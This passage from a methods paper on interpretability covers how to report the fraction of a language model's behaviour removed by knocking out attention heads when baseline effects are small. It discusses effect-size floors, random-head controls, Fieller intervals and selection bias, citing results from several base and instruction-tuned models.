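A small baseline can be a problem even when it is measured precisely. Floro and Benedetto's base models show effects that are tiny but well measured. The table lists these effects beside those of one instruction-tuned model, using the control that blocks the unrelated person's attention.

| Model | Baseline shift (nats) | Standard errors from zero | Change after the knockout (nats) | Change in the control (nats) |
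|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 3.45 | 7.0 | −0.81 | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.192 | 8.1 | −0.026 | +0.011 |
| Nemo-12B, base | 0.103 | 6.0 | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.049 | 5.0 | −0.007 | +0.006 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.044 | 5.3 | −0.004 | +0.003 |

All five baselines meet Freedman and colleagues' threshold of four standard errors, so the 9% reduction in the base version of Mistral does not come from dividing by noise. But the baseline effect in that model is only 0.044 nats, and 9% of that is about 0.004 nats. The matching person's presence lowers the probability of the "either" option by about one percentage point, and the knockout restores less than a tenth of a point.

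The control results are a bigger concern than the size of the effect. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the knockout changes the shift four times as much as the control does, but in the base versions of Mistral and Llama, the control changes it about 80% as much as the knockout, in the opposite direction. The knockout's reductions are statistically significant across the 66 items and the control's increases in these two models are not, so the knockout seems to have a consistent effect. The case for these two models depends on that consistency, because the sizes of the changes alone wouldn't distinguish the knockout from the control.

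A comparison with random heads would help, but Floro and Benedetto ran it only on the instruction-tuned models because they expected the small base effects to make it less sensitive. In the tuned models, the spread among random heads is at most 1%, or about 0.035 nats in Mistral and 0.007 in Llama and Nemo. If the spread is also about 1% in the base version of Mistral, it is 0.0004 nats, and the knockout effect is far larger. If the spread stays at 0.035 nats, the knockout effect can't be distinguished from it. The spread shrinks along with the baseline across the instruction-tuned models, which favours the first possibility, but base Mistral's baseline is nearly 80 times smaller than the tuned version's, so this is a long extrapolation.

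Dividing one of these percentages by another makes the result even less stable. Floro and Benedetto also asked the models directly which identity goes with each item, and compared how much the same knockout reduces each effect. In the base version of Mistral, it removes 42.1% of the effect on the direct question and 9.0% of the effect on the choice, a ratio of 4.67. The instruction-tuned version has a ratio of 1.13. If the 9.0% had been 6.0%, a difference of just over 0.001 nats, the base version's ratio would have been 7. They warn that small baselines can inflate these ratios mechanically and call them indicative only.

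### Where to set a floor

An effect-size floor is a minimum E below which the researcher doesn't calculate N. The obvious unit is the nat. A floor of 0.5 nats, for example, would include only effects that change the odds by a factor of at least 1.65. This floor is easy to state in advance and doesn't depend on the number of prompts. It would exclude all four of Floro and Benedetto's base models.

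But a fixed minimum in nats would also exclude one of the clearest results in Li, Khargonekar and Shen's work on symbol counts, a shift of only 0.24 nats for which a single head passed both the removal and recovery tests. Noise is unlikely to produce both results. The minimum would also be stricter for a model whose logits are all smaller, which would bring back the scale differences that the fraction was meant to remove.

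A floor in raw units may also be lower than the sampling error. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) steers a model that judges earthquake damage from photographs, and divides the change in its threshold for declaring a building unsafe by the change in its ability to tell unsafe buildings from others. Zhou treats a change in ability of 0.10 or less as no change, so that a near-zero denominator doesn't produce a huge ratio. But the test set has 65 buildings, and at the unsteered model's error rates the standard error of the ability score is roughly 0.6. Sampling error could easily produce a measured change well above 0.10 when the true change is zero.

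A floor of four standard errors deals with this and keeps Fieller's interval bounded. But with enough prompts, any nonzero effect will pass, as the base models show. Passing the floor means that E is well measured, but a fraction of E may still be meaningless.

Comparing E with the variation among random heads comes closest to that question. Let s be the standard deviation, in nats, of the changes caused by removing random sets of heads of the same number and from the same layers. Random sets will then often score as much as s/E in either direction. A researcher who wants to interpret fractions as small as f could require

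E ≥ 2s / f

In the instruction-tuned Mistral, s is about 0.035 nats, so interpreting a fraction of 0.10 requires a baseline of at least 2 × 0.035 / 0.10 = 0.7 nats. The model's baseline of 3.45 nats is well above that. The rule requires a set of control knockouts for each model and task, and s also changes with the number of heads and the knockout method. The factor of 2 assumes that the changes are roughly normally distributed. With a hundred or more random sets, it is better to replace 2s with the actual 95th percentile of the changes.

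The two requirements complement each other because the standard error accounts for variation across prompts, while the random heads account for variation across heads. A minimum effect size in nats is worth adding only if the behaviour has to be large enough to matter in practice.

An effect that fails should have no score, rather than a score of 0. An earlier version of Mahale's code for AI agents gave a share of 0 to every step that had no effect on the outcome. This implied that the step's influence was entirely direct, when it had no influence. Giving a head an N of 0 when there was no effect would be a similar error, because it would imply that removing the head left an existing effect intact.

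### How a floor can bias the score

A researcher who chooses the floor after seeing the scores can pick one that gives the result they want. In the example with five prompts, the mean of the ratios is −0.41 with no floor and 0.24 with a floor of 0.5 nats. The second figure is more sensible, but a reader can't know whether the researcher also tried floors of 0.2 and 1.0 and disliked the results. Mahale recorded the change to the pre-registered ranking with its date instead of rewriting the original plan. If no plan was fixed in advance, the next best option is to show the result for several floors.

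A floor set in advance can still cause bias if the researcher applies it to noisy estimates. Suppose a study covers many tasks, each with a true effect of 0.5 nats, half of which comes from the head. The estimates of E have a standard error of 0.3 nats, and the researcher keeps only those above 0.5. The remaining estimates average about 0.74 nats.

The direction of the resulting error depends on what else the noise affects. If the head removes exactly 0.25 nats on every prompt, the loss stays at 0.25 and N is about 0.34. If the researcher measures the remaining effect on separate prompts, it averages 0.25 nats regardless of E, so N is about 0.66. The true value is 0.50 in both cases. The bias disappears if the loss on each prompt is proportional to the effect on that prompt, but the researcher can't assume this. A safer method is to apply the floor on one half of the prompts and calculate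 N on the other half, as Huang does when choosing heads.

On single prompts E contains no sampling error, but a floor on E still biases N because it keeps the prompts on which the components happened to push towards the answer. Suppose a head's contribution varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, and the rest of the model contributes 0.5 nats on average with a standard deviation of 1. Over all prompts the head's N is 0. Over the prompts with an effect above 0.5 nats, the head contributes 0.07 nats on average and its N is 0.05. Measuring random heads on the same selected prompts shows how large this bias is.

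A floor of 0.5 nats also limits N to prompts on which the model shows the behaviour clearly, and the head may matter more or less on the others. The same floor can exclude whole models. It would remove all of Floro and Benedetto's base models, leaving them no evidence that the mechanism forms before instruction tuning.

### A reporting procedure and what it costs

Before running the knockout, the researcher fixes the definition of E, its positive direction, the averaging method and the floor. The researcher then uses half of the prompts to estimate E and apply the floor. On the other half, the researcher reports E and the loss in nats, with their standard errors, and the losses from matched random heads.

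If E fails the floor, the researcher reports only the loss in nats, without a fraction. If E passes, the researcher also reports N as a ratio of means with Fieller's interval, and the median of the prompt-level ratios as a check. The number of tasks or prompts that failed should appear next to the score, along with the results at half and twice the floor. This procedure gives every head on a task the same denominator, which keeps their scores comparable, whereas choosing prompts separately for each head would not.

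Measuring a small baseline effect reliably mainly takes more prompts. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of σ, a mean effect of E reaches four standard errors with about (4σ/E)² independent prompts, so halving the effect quadruples the number needed. With σ = 0.7 nats, as in the Fieller example, this is 2 prompts for an effect of 2.0 nats, 196 for 0.2 nats and 3,136 for 0.05 nats. Splitting the data doubles each number. The formula is useful only for small effects, because a standard error estimated from two prompts is unreliable.

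Even then the fraction may be imprecise. With 196 prompts instead of 100, the interval for an effect of 0.2 nats and a loss of 0.3 narrows from 0.92–4.1 to 1.05–2.7, which shows that the knockout reverses the effect, but not by how much. Each draw of random heads also adds a full set of runs, on both prompts of every pair if E is a shift. This takes minutes for a small model, but for a model with thousands of heads and prompts of 100,000 tokens, like the one Saha Roy studied, it may take more compute than the rest of the experiment. The researcher may then reasonably report the loss in nats and leave out the fraction.
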